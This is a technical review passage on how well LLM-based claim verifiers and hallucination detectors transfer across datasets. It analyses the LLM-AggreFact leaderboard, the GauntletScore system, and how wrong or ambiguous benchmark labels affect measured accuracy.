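If training on a single dataset teaches a verifier patterns that don't transfer, training on varied data should work better. Zhao and Flanigan (2025) tested this with synthetic data in *SYNTHVERIFY*. They had an LLM list many subject areas, write an evidence document for each, and write claims of all three kinds about each document. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight LLM, after different kinds of training. Guessing would score about 33% on the first two datasets and 50% on CovidFact, which has two labels.

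| Training data | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | CovidFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| FEVER | 40.3 | 43.8 | 61.0 |
| Varied synthetic data | 49.6 | 55.7 | 65.5 |
| Both | 50.4 | 58.6 | 67.0 |

FEVER helped on all three, but the varied data helped more, and adding FEVER to the varied data gained at most three more points. The paper's examples of subject areas include climate science and health, so the model had probably already seen some of the test datasets' subjects, though not the datasets themselves.

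Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, compared separate and joint training on two question-answering datasets, MedHallu (medical) and HaluEval (general). Their detector, HaluCheck, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to prefer correct answers to hallucinated ones. They describe its input as a context, a question and an instruction, but it must also receive the answer to be judged. The task is therefore close to document-claim verification, except that the claim is an answer to a question. The table shows F1 (%), with hallucinated answers as the positive class.

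| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 72.6 |
| MedHallu | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| HaluEval | 67.5 | 79.3 |
| Both | 75.9 | 73.3 |

Each model trained on one dataset scored 10 to 12 points lower on the other dataset than on its own. Pandit and colleagues conclude that both models overfit to their training data. Compared with the untrained model (first row), training on HaluEval raised the MedHallu score by almost 18 points, so much of what the model learned did transfer. Training on MedHallu's medical questions lowered the score on HaluEval's general questions to 10 points below the untrained model's.

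Joint training gave the best result on MedHallu, but on HaluEval it was six points worse than training on HaluEval alone and hardly better than no training. Neither result shows transfer, because the model was trained on examples from both datasets. Mixing brought only a modest gain on three datasets outside the mixture, where HaluCheck's average accuracy was 59.2%, against 54.6% for the untrained model.

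Two of these figures are uncertain. The paper reports 75.3% for joint training on HaluEval in its main results but 73.3% in its comparison of training sets. Only the lower figure is consistent with the precision and accuracy printed beside it, assuming that half the test answers are hallucinated, as the other HaluEval results imply. The paper also reports the same F1, precision and accuracy on MedHallu for the MedHallu-only model and for another version of HaluCheck, so one set may be a copying error.

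Another problem with using HaluEval as training data is that its hallucinations were written on purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on HaluEval and on datasets of errors that LLMs made by accident. All five scored above 80% F1 on HaluEval, and a fine-tuned one reached 99.6%, but none reached 70% on the accidental errors. A detector can probably learn to recognise how the deliberate hallucinations are written, which doesn't help it detect ordinary LLM mistakes.

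Detectors that read an LLM's internal activity seem to transfer even less well. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), average F1 fell from about 72% on the training benchmark to 44% on others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that such methods did no better than chance on new data. These detectors use more than the text of the document and claim, so their failures are only indirect evidence about verifiers. However, *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that LettuceDetect, which works without access to the LLM's internals, also did well on the kind of data it was trained on and worse on other datasets.

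### A verifier for financial claims

A general verifier can also fail when the subject changes. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCheck-7B on FinDVer, a set of claims about financial documents. When MiniCheck-7B accepted a claim, it was right 86.4% of the time, but it accepted only 45.6% of the supported claims.

The researchers then trained it on 14,304 synthetic examples built from financial documents. An LLM extracted numerical claims. Other steps reworded them, removed the evidence, changed figures, or attributed figures to the wrong year or company. Two other LLMs checked the labels.

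| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own test set | 71.7% | 86.7% | 58.2% | 85.0% |
| FinDVer | 69.2% | 75.6% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
| Fin-Fact | 58.6% | 62.6% | 38.6% | 47.4% |

The training also improved accuracy on other financial datasets, but by less than half as much as on FISCAL's own test set. On FinDVer, the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the verifier rejected about 93% of unsupported claims (its TNR) both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from accepting more supported claims. A lower threshold might also have raised the TPR, but it would probably have lowered the TNR somewhat.

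Rewording seems to have been the most useful step. Without the reworded claims in training, the TPR on FISCAL's own test set was 53.0%, lower than before any financial training. The original verifier may have been rejecting claims because they were phrased differently from the document. But rewording also adds supported examples, so the change in label balance may explain part of the benefit. All three test sets are financial, so they don't test whether the specialised verifier became worse at checking other subjects.

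### A more successful transfer

Bai and colleagues obtained broader gains with their planted errors. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 15,660 examples made from news and encyclopaedia articles, then tested them on six datasets of search answers, expert questions, reasoning steps and dialogue summaries. The Qwen3 model's average macro F1 rose from 72.5% to 83.7%, with gains on all six datasets. The gain was largest on ClaimVerify (66.1% to 89.6%) and smallest on summaries of media interviews (77.7% to 80.4%).

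The same examples raised a Llama model from 62.4% to 77.5%, still below the four older verifiers in the comparison, which scored 79.4% to 81.4%. How well training transfers therefore depends partly on the model being trained. Some of the Llama model's gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the researchers' program could read only 24% of its answers on their own benchmark before training.

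Training the model to name the type of error seems to have helped it generalise. Bai and colleagues trained another Qwen3 model on the same examples with two labels, hallucinated or not, and it did much worse on the six outside datasets. Naming the error requires a model to identify how the claim and the document differ, while a model trained with two labels can more easily rely on superficial signs specific to the training data.

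### Whole fact-checking systems on new datasets

The tests so far give the verifier its evidence. A fact-checking system often has to find the evidence first, and a new dataset can cause problems at either stage. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four datasets:

- AVeriTeC has political and social-media claims, with web pages as evidence.
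- SciFact has expert-written biomedical claims and a collection of 5,183 research abstracts.
- ClimateCheck has social-media claims about climate and 394,269 abstracts.
- ClimateFEVER (the Climate-FEVER of the earlier tables) has real climate claims, with Wikipedia passages as evidence.

SANCTUARY and AIC CTU search for documents and then judge the claim. Both were built for a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, in which AIC CTU came first and SANCTUARY second. The study also includes two Llama 3.1 models, tested both with documents from a keyword search and with the claim alone. Four simpler classifiers were trained on each dataset in turn and given no evidence, to test whether a claim's wording reveals its label. The table shows macro F1 (%) for some of the systems.

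| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word-count classifier | none | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer | none | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 70B | none | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | retrieved | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | retrieved | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
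| AIC CTU | retrieved | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY transferred well to SciFact, scoring 70.0% even though it wasn't built for that dataset. Usmanova and colleagues think this is because it groups related sentences into units that resemble SciFact's evidence. But it scored 31.5% on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing.

The size of this fall is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It lists SANCTUARY's F1 scores for the three labels on ClimateCheck as 70.8%, 45.2% and 37.1%, which would give a macro F1 of 51.0%, higher than the main results report. Llama 70B with retrieved documents shows the same discrepancy on this dataset, where its label scores average 49.9% but the main results give 32.0%. Even at 51.0%, SANCTUARY would score 19 points lower on ClimateCheck than on SciFact, and lower than the classifiers that saw no evidence.

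Those classifiers learned from ClimateCheck's own training data and could use only the wording of the claim. Their scores of about 60% show that the wording partly predicts the label in this dataset, so a system can do well on it without reading any document or being able to check facts.

Rankings changed with the measure as well as the dataset. AIC CTU won the AVeriTeC competition and leads SANCTUARY by 53.6% to 22.0% on the official score, which depends on the evidence as well as the verdicts. SANCTUARY is more accurate on the verdicts alone, with 70.9% against 60.6%. On ClimateCheck, AIC CTU has the higher accuracy and SANCTUARY the higher macro F1.

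### Was it the search or the verifier?

Poor retrieval is part of the problem on ClimateCheck. SANCTUARY's first five search results contained 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact, but only 12% on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck's social-media claims share few words with the scientific abstracts. For one joking post about disappearing ice caps, the search returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature.

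To measure the effect, Usmanova and colleagues gave the two Llama models gold evidence, which human annotators had selected. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher than with retrieved evidence. The next table shows accuracy (%) for Llama 70B. The last row adds the published gains to the row above. Its values are approximate, because the gold-evidence test seems to have used a different keyword search as its baseline, and the doubts described earlier also apply to the ClimateCheck figures.

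| Evidence given to Llama 70B | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Retrieved | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Gold (approximate) | 85 | 65 | 50 | 66 |

For this model, the figures don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On SciFact, gold evidence removed about 18 points of error and left about 35, and it removed no more than about half of the errors on any of the four datasets. The remaining errors come from the verifier or from faulty labels. The scores with gold evidence are the relevant ones for choosing a document-claim verifier, because only in those tests was the right document certain to be present.

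Scores with retrieved evidence can also make a verifier look worse than it is. Suppose the correct label is "refuted", but the search returns a page on another subject. "Not enough information" is the right label for that page, but a verifier that gives this answer is still marked wrong.

The results were different when the researchers repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims.

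| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC accuracy | ClimateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved, with a second search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, most of this model's errors came from retrieval, since using gold evidence instead of retrieved evidence raised its accuracy by 49 points and cut its error rate to 13%. It scored 81.0% without any evidence, which suggests that it had memorised many of the answers and that its gold-evidence score partly reflects this. On ClimateCheck, gold evidence raised accuracy by only 11 points, and the model still got 29% of the claims wrong.

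## How do the best verifiers score across many datasets?

The best verifiers as of November 2026 average about 79% balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact. On the ten datasets in the benchmark's first release, the top score is only about three points above GPT-4's in 2024. Scores also vary widely by dataset, and the same verifier can score 60% on one and 90% on another.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

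*MiniCheck* builds the benchmark from existing datasets with human labels. It excludes datasets in which people planted errors in the claims, because the benchmark is meant to contain errors that models made by accident. The documents cover news, dialogue, science and healthcare, among other subjects.

| Dataset | Documents | Claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News articles | Multi-sentence summaries by fine-tuned models | 558 |
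| AggreFact-XSum | News articles | One-sentence summaries by fine-tuned models | 558 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interviews | Sentences from LLM summaries | 726 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Council meetings | Sentences from LLM summaries | 772 |
| WiCE | Web pages that Wikipedia cites | Wikipedia text written by people | 358 |
| REVEAL | Wikipedia passages | Single steps of LLM reasoning | 1,710 |
| ClaimVerify | Web pages that search engines cite | Sentences from the search engines' answers | 1,088 |
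| FactCheck-GPT | Evidence found after the LLM answered | Atomic facts from the answers | 1,566 |
| ExpertQA | Evidence found before or after the LLM answered | Sentences answering experts' questions | 3,702 |
| LFQA | Documents retrieved for a question | Sentences from long LLM answers | 1,911 |
| RAGTruth | Texts given to an LLM | Sentences from its responses | 16,371 |

The benchmark has a development split for choosing prompts and settings, and a test split for the published score. MiniCheck's developers kept the existing splits for six of the original ten datasets. They randomly divided each of the other four in half, keeping all answers to the same question in the same half. The maintainers added RAGTruth after the first release.

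The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of its eleven datasets and takes the plain mean, so each dataset counts equally regardless of its size. If the datasets were weighted by their number of claims, the result would mostly measure performance on RAGTruth, which supplies 56% of the 29,320 test claims, while WiCE supplies about 1%.

Pooling the claims would cause a second problem, because some datasets consist mostly of supported claims and others mostly of unsupported ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on 45 development claims from each dataset. Jev's balanced accuracy was 79.3% with all the claims pooled, but averaged 73.3% when calculated separately for each dataset.

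Their label counts show how misleading the pooled figure can be. Suppose a verifier accepts every claim from the six datasets where most claims are supported and rejects every claim from the other five. It would accept 230 of the 297 supported claims and reject 158 of the 198 unsupported ones, for a pooled balanced accuracy of 78.6%. But it would score exactly 50% on each dataset, because it treats every claim in a dataset the same way.

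### The leaderboard in November 2026

The next table gives the balanced accuracy (%) of the six systems with the highest averages. *GauntletScore* copied these scores from the leaderboard and rechecked them on 15 November 2026. The systems are Bespoke Labs' two Nimble models, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra.

| Dataset | nimble-v4-max | Clef | Decider v1.2 | Jev 1.13.0 | d1-ultra | nimble-v4 |
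|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 67.6 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 78.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 73.3 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 82.4 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| WiCE | 87.1 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| REVEAL | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 88.6 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.9 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
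| FactCheck-GPT | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| ExpertQA | 60.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| LFQA | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| RAGTruth | 90.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| **Mean** | **79.5** | **79.0** | **78.7** | **78.7** | **78.5** | **77.8** |

All six systems score about 60% on ExpertQA and about 90% on REVEAL. This gap of roughly 30 points is much larger than the 1.7 points between the first and last averages in the table. Accuracy will therefore probably depend much more on the text being checked than on which of the six systems is used.

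The ranking of the systems also changes from dataset to dataset. Each of the six comes first, or ties for first, on at least one dataset. For example, nimble-v4 has the lowest average of the six but the best score on AggreFact-CNN.

All six are decision models, which have uses beyond checking claims. Ollama (2026) suggests using such models to sort support tickets and moderate content. Bespoke Labs' model card *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* describes an earlier Nimble as a small trained addition to the open-weight LLM Qwen3.5-9B. All six now outscore Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier that averages 77.4%. This is some evidence that general training transfers to claim checking, although the six models' training data may have included similar document-claim pairs.

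### GauntletScore

GauntletScore is a fact-checking system that combines three models, which its developers call readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models, and Reader C is a frontier LLM, one of the strongest general models available. *GauntletScore* describes the procedure:

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. The system puts each part of the claim to Readers A and B as a question with a fixed set of answers.
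3. Reader C also checks the claim, unless A and B both find it supported with high confidence.
4. A fixed rule combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported, and each answer raises or lowers the odds by a limited amount. Answers that rest on the same evidence count once, and the claim holds only if all its parts hold.
5. A contradiction counts only if two readers find it. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

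Readers A and B settled 20% of the test claims without Reader C, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The system needed the more expensive Reader C for the other 80%.

GauntletScore averaged 79.51% on the test split, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. nimble-v4-max scored 79.45%, which is within that interval, so the two are statistically tied. GauntletScore's developers finalised the system before the test and ran each test claim only once. They released all the verdicts, so others can check the score. But outsiders can't rerun the system, because its code, prompts and the identity of its readers are secret. Both authors are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore.

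On the same claims, GauntletScore beat Reader A by 1.66 points and Reader B by 2.17, and both leads are statistically significant. About half of the lead over Reader A comes from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and Reader A caught 21. Much of GauntletScore's lead over Reader A on the whole benchmark therefore depends on about a dozen summaries.

Reader C, the frontier LLM in GauntletScore, did about as well alone as the whole system. When asked one question about each of 2,992 test claims, it averaged 79.63%, compared with GauntletScore's 80.00% on the same claims. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.66 to +1.37 points, so GauntletScore has no significant lead over its strongest reader. However, GauntletScore records the answers behind each verdict, so a reviewer can inspect them.

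### Progress since 2024

Averages from before and after RAGTruth was added aren't comparable. Most verifiers score higher on RAGTruth than on the average dataset, so adding it raised their averages. Adding RAGTruth as the eleventh dataset raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 74.1% in *MiniCheck* to 74.8% in the later leaderboard figures that Bergeron and colleagues reproduce. Its scores on the original ten datasets are the same in both sources.

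*ThinknCheck* (2026) introduces a verifier with only one billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. The paper compares the verifier's average of 78.1% on eleven datasets with GPT-4's average of 75.3% on ten, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. It also lists GPT-4o at 75.9%, slightly above GPT-4, but GPT-4o scored 75.1% on the ten datasets that both models were tested on.

The next table compares systems on the original ten datasets, using means calculated from their published dataset scores.

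| System | Year of result | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 2024 | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% | 79.5% |

On this basis, the best published system on the leaderboard scored 3.1 points higher than the 2024 GPT-4, reducing the error by about an eighth. It scored higher on all ten datasets, but two-thirds of the total gain came from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA. The gain was 1.2 points on ExpertQA and 0.3 on FactCheck-GPT.

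On four of the ten datasets, a system from 2024 still beats all six November leaders, by at most 2.1 points. MiniCheck-FT5 does so on AggreFact-CNN, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on TofuEval-MediaS, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TofuEval-MeetB and ExpertQA.

Costs have fallen much more than error rates. GPT-4 cost about $8 per thousand claims in 2024, while Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand in Do Rosario and Atef's test. Jev's leaderboard scores average 77.9% on the original ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

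### Why have scores risen so little?

Verification scores rose by only three points, which is surprising because LLMs improved enormously over the same period. One clue is that different systems fail on the same claims. Do Rosario and Atef gave their 495 claims to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier LLM. Both models got the same 66 wrong, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Either these claims are hard for both models, or the claims or their labels are flawed.

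Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average score only from 73.8% to 74.1%, a difference well within the noise. But this was a weak test of reasoning, because the prompt instructed the model not to write any out. Even at high effort, it used a median of only 21 reasoning tokens per claim.

Faulty labels are one possible cause of low scores. If 10% of the claims under each label were marked wrongly, a verifier that made no mistakes would score only 90%. Faulty labels could also explain why very different systems score about the same. On ExpertQA, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 59.0% in 2024 with 770 million parameters, and GauntletScore's frontier reader scored 60.3% on a sample in 2026. But faulty labels could fully explain these scores only if the error rates for the two labels averaged about 40%.

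The datasets may also follow different labelling rules. If so, a verifier that applies a single standard of support will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. GauntletScore is stricter than its Reader A, and it scored 9.3 points higher than Reader A on AggreFact-CNN but 3.9 points lower on WiCE. According to *GauntletScore*, the verifier's mistakes on WiCE mostly came from rejecting fair paraphrases or objecting to trivial missing details. AI agents did that error analysis, and no person checked it.

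A third possible explanation is missing context, though it can't fully explain the results either. The verifier sees a single claim, while the annotators may have seen the question or the rest of the answer. In the rewriting test in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 changed 47% of the claims in ExpertQA and only 11% of those in REVEAL, which fits the low scores on ExpertQA and the high ones on REVEAL. But it also changed 57% of the claims in LFQA, where five of the six leading systems score about 88% or 89%.

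Some claims are also hard to check even when the label is right and nothing is missing. AggreFact-CNN pairs full news articles with summaries that are mostly correct, so a verifier may have to find one wrong detail among several true ones. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. Reader C also did well on this dataset alone, with 75.0% on a sample. Better methods can evidently still reduce the error on this dataset, so the verifiers caused at least some of it.

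Long documents probably make claims harder to check. GauntletScore averaged 81.0% on documents of fewer than 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. It did worst on documents of 400 to 799 words, at 75.8%, so length isn't the only factor. The mix of datasets also differs between these groups.

### Is a high average evidence of transfer?

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the tests as zero-shot, and *MiniCheck* does not tune a separate threshold for each dataset. This makes LLM-AggreFact closer to a test of transfer than benchmarks that allow such tuning. Developers can still adapt a system to these eleven datasets, because the development split comes from the same sources as the test split.

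GauntletScore's developers used 7,086 development claims to choose its rules and thresholds. The finished system scored 80.07% on those claims, 79.26% on a new batch of development claims and 79.51% on the test split. The small differences suggest that the developers didn't overfit much to individual claims. But all three scores come from the same eleven datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the rules are tailored to the style of those datasets.

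Rules that help on the development split may do little on the test split. Based on development results, GauntletScore's developers adopted a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. On the test split, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The gain and the loss are almost equal as percentages, at about 0.45% of all unsupported claims and about 0.47% of all supported ones.

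Tuning on a small sample can inflate a score more. The combination of Jev and Astra that Do Rosario and Atef simulated uses a threshold to determine which claims to pass to Astra. It scored 75.8% when they chose the threshold using the same 495 claims they scored it on, and 74.1% when they chose it using separate claims. This 1.7-point difference is as large as the gap between the first and sixth systems on the leaderboard.

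The test labels are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Do Rosario and Atef can't rule this out for either of their models, and *GauntletScore* makes the same point about every system on the leaderboard. Memorised labels would raise benchmark scores without making a verifier better on new text. The effect has probably been small so far, since a model that remembered most of the labels would score far above 60% on ExpertQA.

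Small leads on the leaderboard also mean little. The leaderboard has no confidence intervals, and its top five systems are within one point of each other, while GauntletScore's confidence interval is two points wide. AggreFact-CNN has so few unsupported claims that changing the verdict on one of them moves the average over all eleven datasets by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max.

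Jev's score varies between evaluations. When Do Rosario and Atef ran it twice on the same 495 claims, it averaged 72.4% and 73.3%. The same version scores 78.7% on the leaderboard, which uses the full test split and may also have used a different prompt.

### Predicting the score on a twelfth dataset

GauntletScore's confidence interval estimates how much its average would change with other claims from the same eleven datasets. It doesn't estimate the score on a new dataset, and scores vary widely between datasets. If we predict nimble-v4-max's score on each dataset from its average on the other ten, the prediction is wrong by 8.3 points on average. For ExpertQA, the prediction would be 81.4%, which is 21 points too high.

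The maintainers added RAGTruth after the original ten datasets, so it can be used to test how well a verifier's average predicts its score on a new dataset. GPT-4o averaged 75.1% on the original ten and scored 84.3% on RAGTruth. The figures for nimble-v4-max were 78.4% and 90.5%. The averages were therefore too low by 9.2 and 12.1 points.

The eleven datasets also aren't a random sample of the texts people want to check. *MiniCheck* notes that the datasets don't require a verifier to combine evidence from several documents or from distant parts of one. The AggreFact summaries come from fine-tuned summarisation models, whose errors may differ from those of current LLMs.

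Large differences between verifiers are more likely to carry over to a new dataset than their exact scores. For example, MiniCheck-FT5 averages 13.7 points more than T5-NLI-Mixed and beats it on nine of LLM-AggreFact's original ten datasets. But a verifier with a good average can still do poorly on a new subject. MiniCheck-7B averages 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, while its published results on FinDVer's financial claims imply a balanced accuracy of about 69%.

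## How much of the measured error comes from wrong or ambiguous labels?

Wrong labels can make a verifier look less accurate than it is. In the most direct test, researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples from a sample of fourteen benchmarks. This reduced the measured error of nine verifiers by between a fifth and almost a half. The corrected scores probably overstate the accuracy of language models, because the researchers only looked for bad labels where a language model's answer differed from the label.

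### Cleaning the labels of fourteen benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, SciFact, Hover (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (complex material such as financial tables). They first used an LLM, given each claim without its document, to drop claims too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the examples. Dropping claims that nearly copied their document removed another 3%. They then balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 examples.

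They searched these for bad labels in three steps:

1. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and explained their verdicts. On 40% of the examples, at least one LLM disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations using three separate prompts. One asked whether the explanation checked every part of the claim, another whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and the third whether each step was justified. Only 344 examples passed all three.
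3. Two researchers read each of the 344 explanations and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both accepted the explanation and saw nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both rejected it and saw nothing debatable, they counted a model error. They counted the remaining cases as ambiguous.

Two readers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 examples), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 model errors. The original label was clearly right in only a fifth of the cases they read. The task was hard for people too, taking about four minutes per example, and the readers agreed on only 52.4% of examples in the first round. They then rechecked their disagreements to rule out careless mistakes.

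Seo and colleagues sort the ambiguous examples into four kinds, and 2.5% fit none of them.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called "Richardson" | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says its tweet was a joke and it meant no offence | The company apologised for the tweet |
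| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants | The language uses the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives American men's average weight as 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Most people would probably accept "around 198" for 197.9. A single reader's doubt could make an example ambiguous, so 9.1% is a generous count.

The researchers put the ambiguous examples into a dataset called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, into ClearFacts. The table shows macro F1 (%) for six of the nine verifiers they compared. The two R1 models are open-weight LLMs trained on the output of a reasoning model.

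| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | Change in rank | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st → 1st | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd → 5th | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd → 2nd | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th → 3rd | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th → 4th | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9th → 9th | 13.5 |

Every score rose, but MiniCheck-7B gained less than the other verifiers and fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels can mislead people who compare verifiers.

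The change in ranking looks less dramatic when the results are separated by benchmark. On the LLM-AggreFact examples, MiniCheck-7B was second both before cleaning (81.6%) and after it (86.7%), and it stayed ahead of o1, which rose from 77.3% to 85.4%. MiniCheck-7B fell in the overall ranking because of Hover and CoverBench, where it was already weak and cleaning raised its scores by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. There is therefore little sign here that bad labels had put the wrong verifiers at the top of LLM-AggreFact, although they did exaggerate MiniCheck-7B's lead over o1.

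### How wrong labels lower the highest possible score

AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, changed the most. Seo and colleagues' sample had 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries before cleaning, and 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous summaries afterwards. (The new counts add up to 95 rather than 94, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.) The supported group grew by 15, so about 15 labels must have changed from unsupported to supported.

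Suppose exactly 15 changed, and a perfect verifier agrees with the old labels on everything else. Scored against the old labels, it would get:

- TPR = 47 / 47 = 100%
- TNR = (47 − 15) / 47 = 32 / 47 ≈ 68%
- Balanced accuracy = (100% + 68%) / 2 = 84%

The ambiguous summaries could lower balanced accuracy further, to about 72%, if they all had the old label "unsupported" and the verifier accepted every one. It would then catch only 21 of the 47.

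The six leading systems in November 2026 score 64% to 68% on AggreFact-CNN. If the 84% ceiling applied to the full dataset, wrong labels would account for up to half of their error. But that ceiling is an estimate from a filtered sample of 94 summaries, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

ExpertQA, where the leading systems score only about 60%, also has many disputed labels. Cleaning a sample of 100 examples removed 14 as ambiguous and changed at least seven labels. On the remaining 86, o1 scored 83.8%, which means about 14 errors. If o1 had disagreed with the old label in all 21 disputed cases, it would have made about 35 errors on the original 100. Disputed labels may therefore explain more than half of o1's errors on this sample, but not all of them.

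### Do the corrections favour language models?

The search could only move labels towards an LLM's verdict. If all four LLMs agreed with a wrong label, nobody checked it, and a verifier that gave the right answer was still marked wrong. Seo and colleagues left those four LLMs out of the comparison to reduce this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and R1-Llama belongs to the same family as a third.

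The people who checked the labels saw the LLM's argument before they decided. They were encouraged to consult ChatGPT when it would help, but warned not to trust it fully. A persuasive argument may have led some of them to reject an original label that they would have chosen on their own.

The four LLMs were prompted to accept claims that the document strongly implied, even if it didn't state them, so they would tend to accept some claims that a strict annotator rejected. This could explain why the corrections changed more labels from unsupported to supported than the reverse.

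Scores on GrayFacts are low partly because of how its examples were selected. Guessing would score about 50%, but o1 scored 9.4%. An example could enter GrayFacts only if an LLM had disagreed with its label, and similar LLMs will usually disagree with it too. Seo and colleagues were surprised that the small Llama 3.1 8B beat o1 on this set, and suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways. A simpler explanation is that a weak model agrees less often with the four LLMs that selected the examples.

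Disagreement between two strong models is better evidence that the GrayFacts examples are ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the human labels. The models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of about 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original datasets. They had balanced the labels and read only a fifth of the examples. The true rate could be higher, since they filtered out many vague or ambiguous claims before counting and never checked the labels that all four LLMs accepted.

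Seo and colleagues mostly found labels that were too strict, but an earlier check of AggreFact suggests that labels can also be too lenient. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) examined 101 cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label. In 80 of them, an annotator judged that GPT-4's explanation was at least partly correct in identifying an error in the summary. Both studies started from an LLM's disagreements with the labels, so the LLM and its prompt may have influenced which kind of mistake they found.

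### Do worked examples help?

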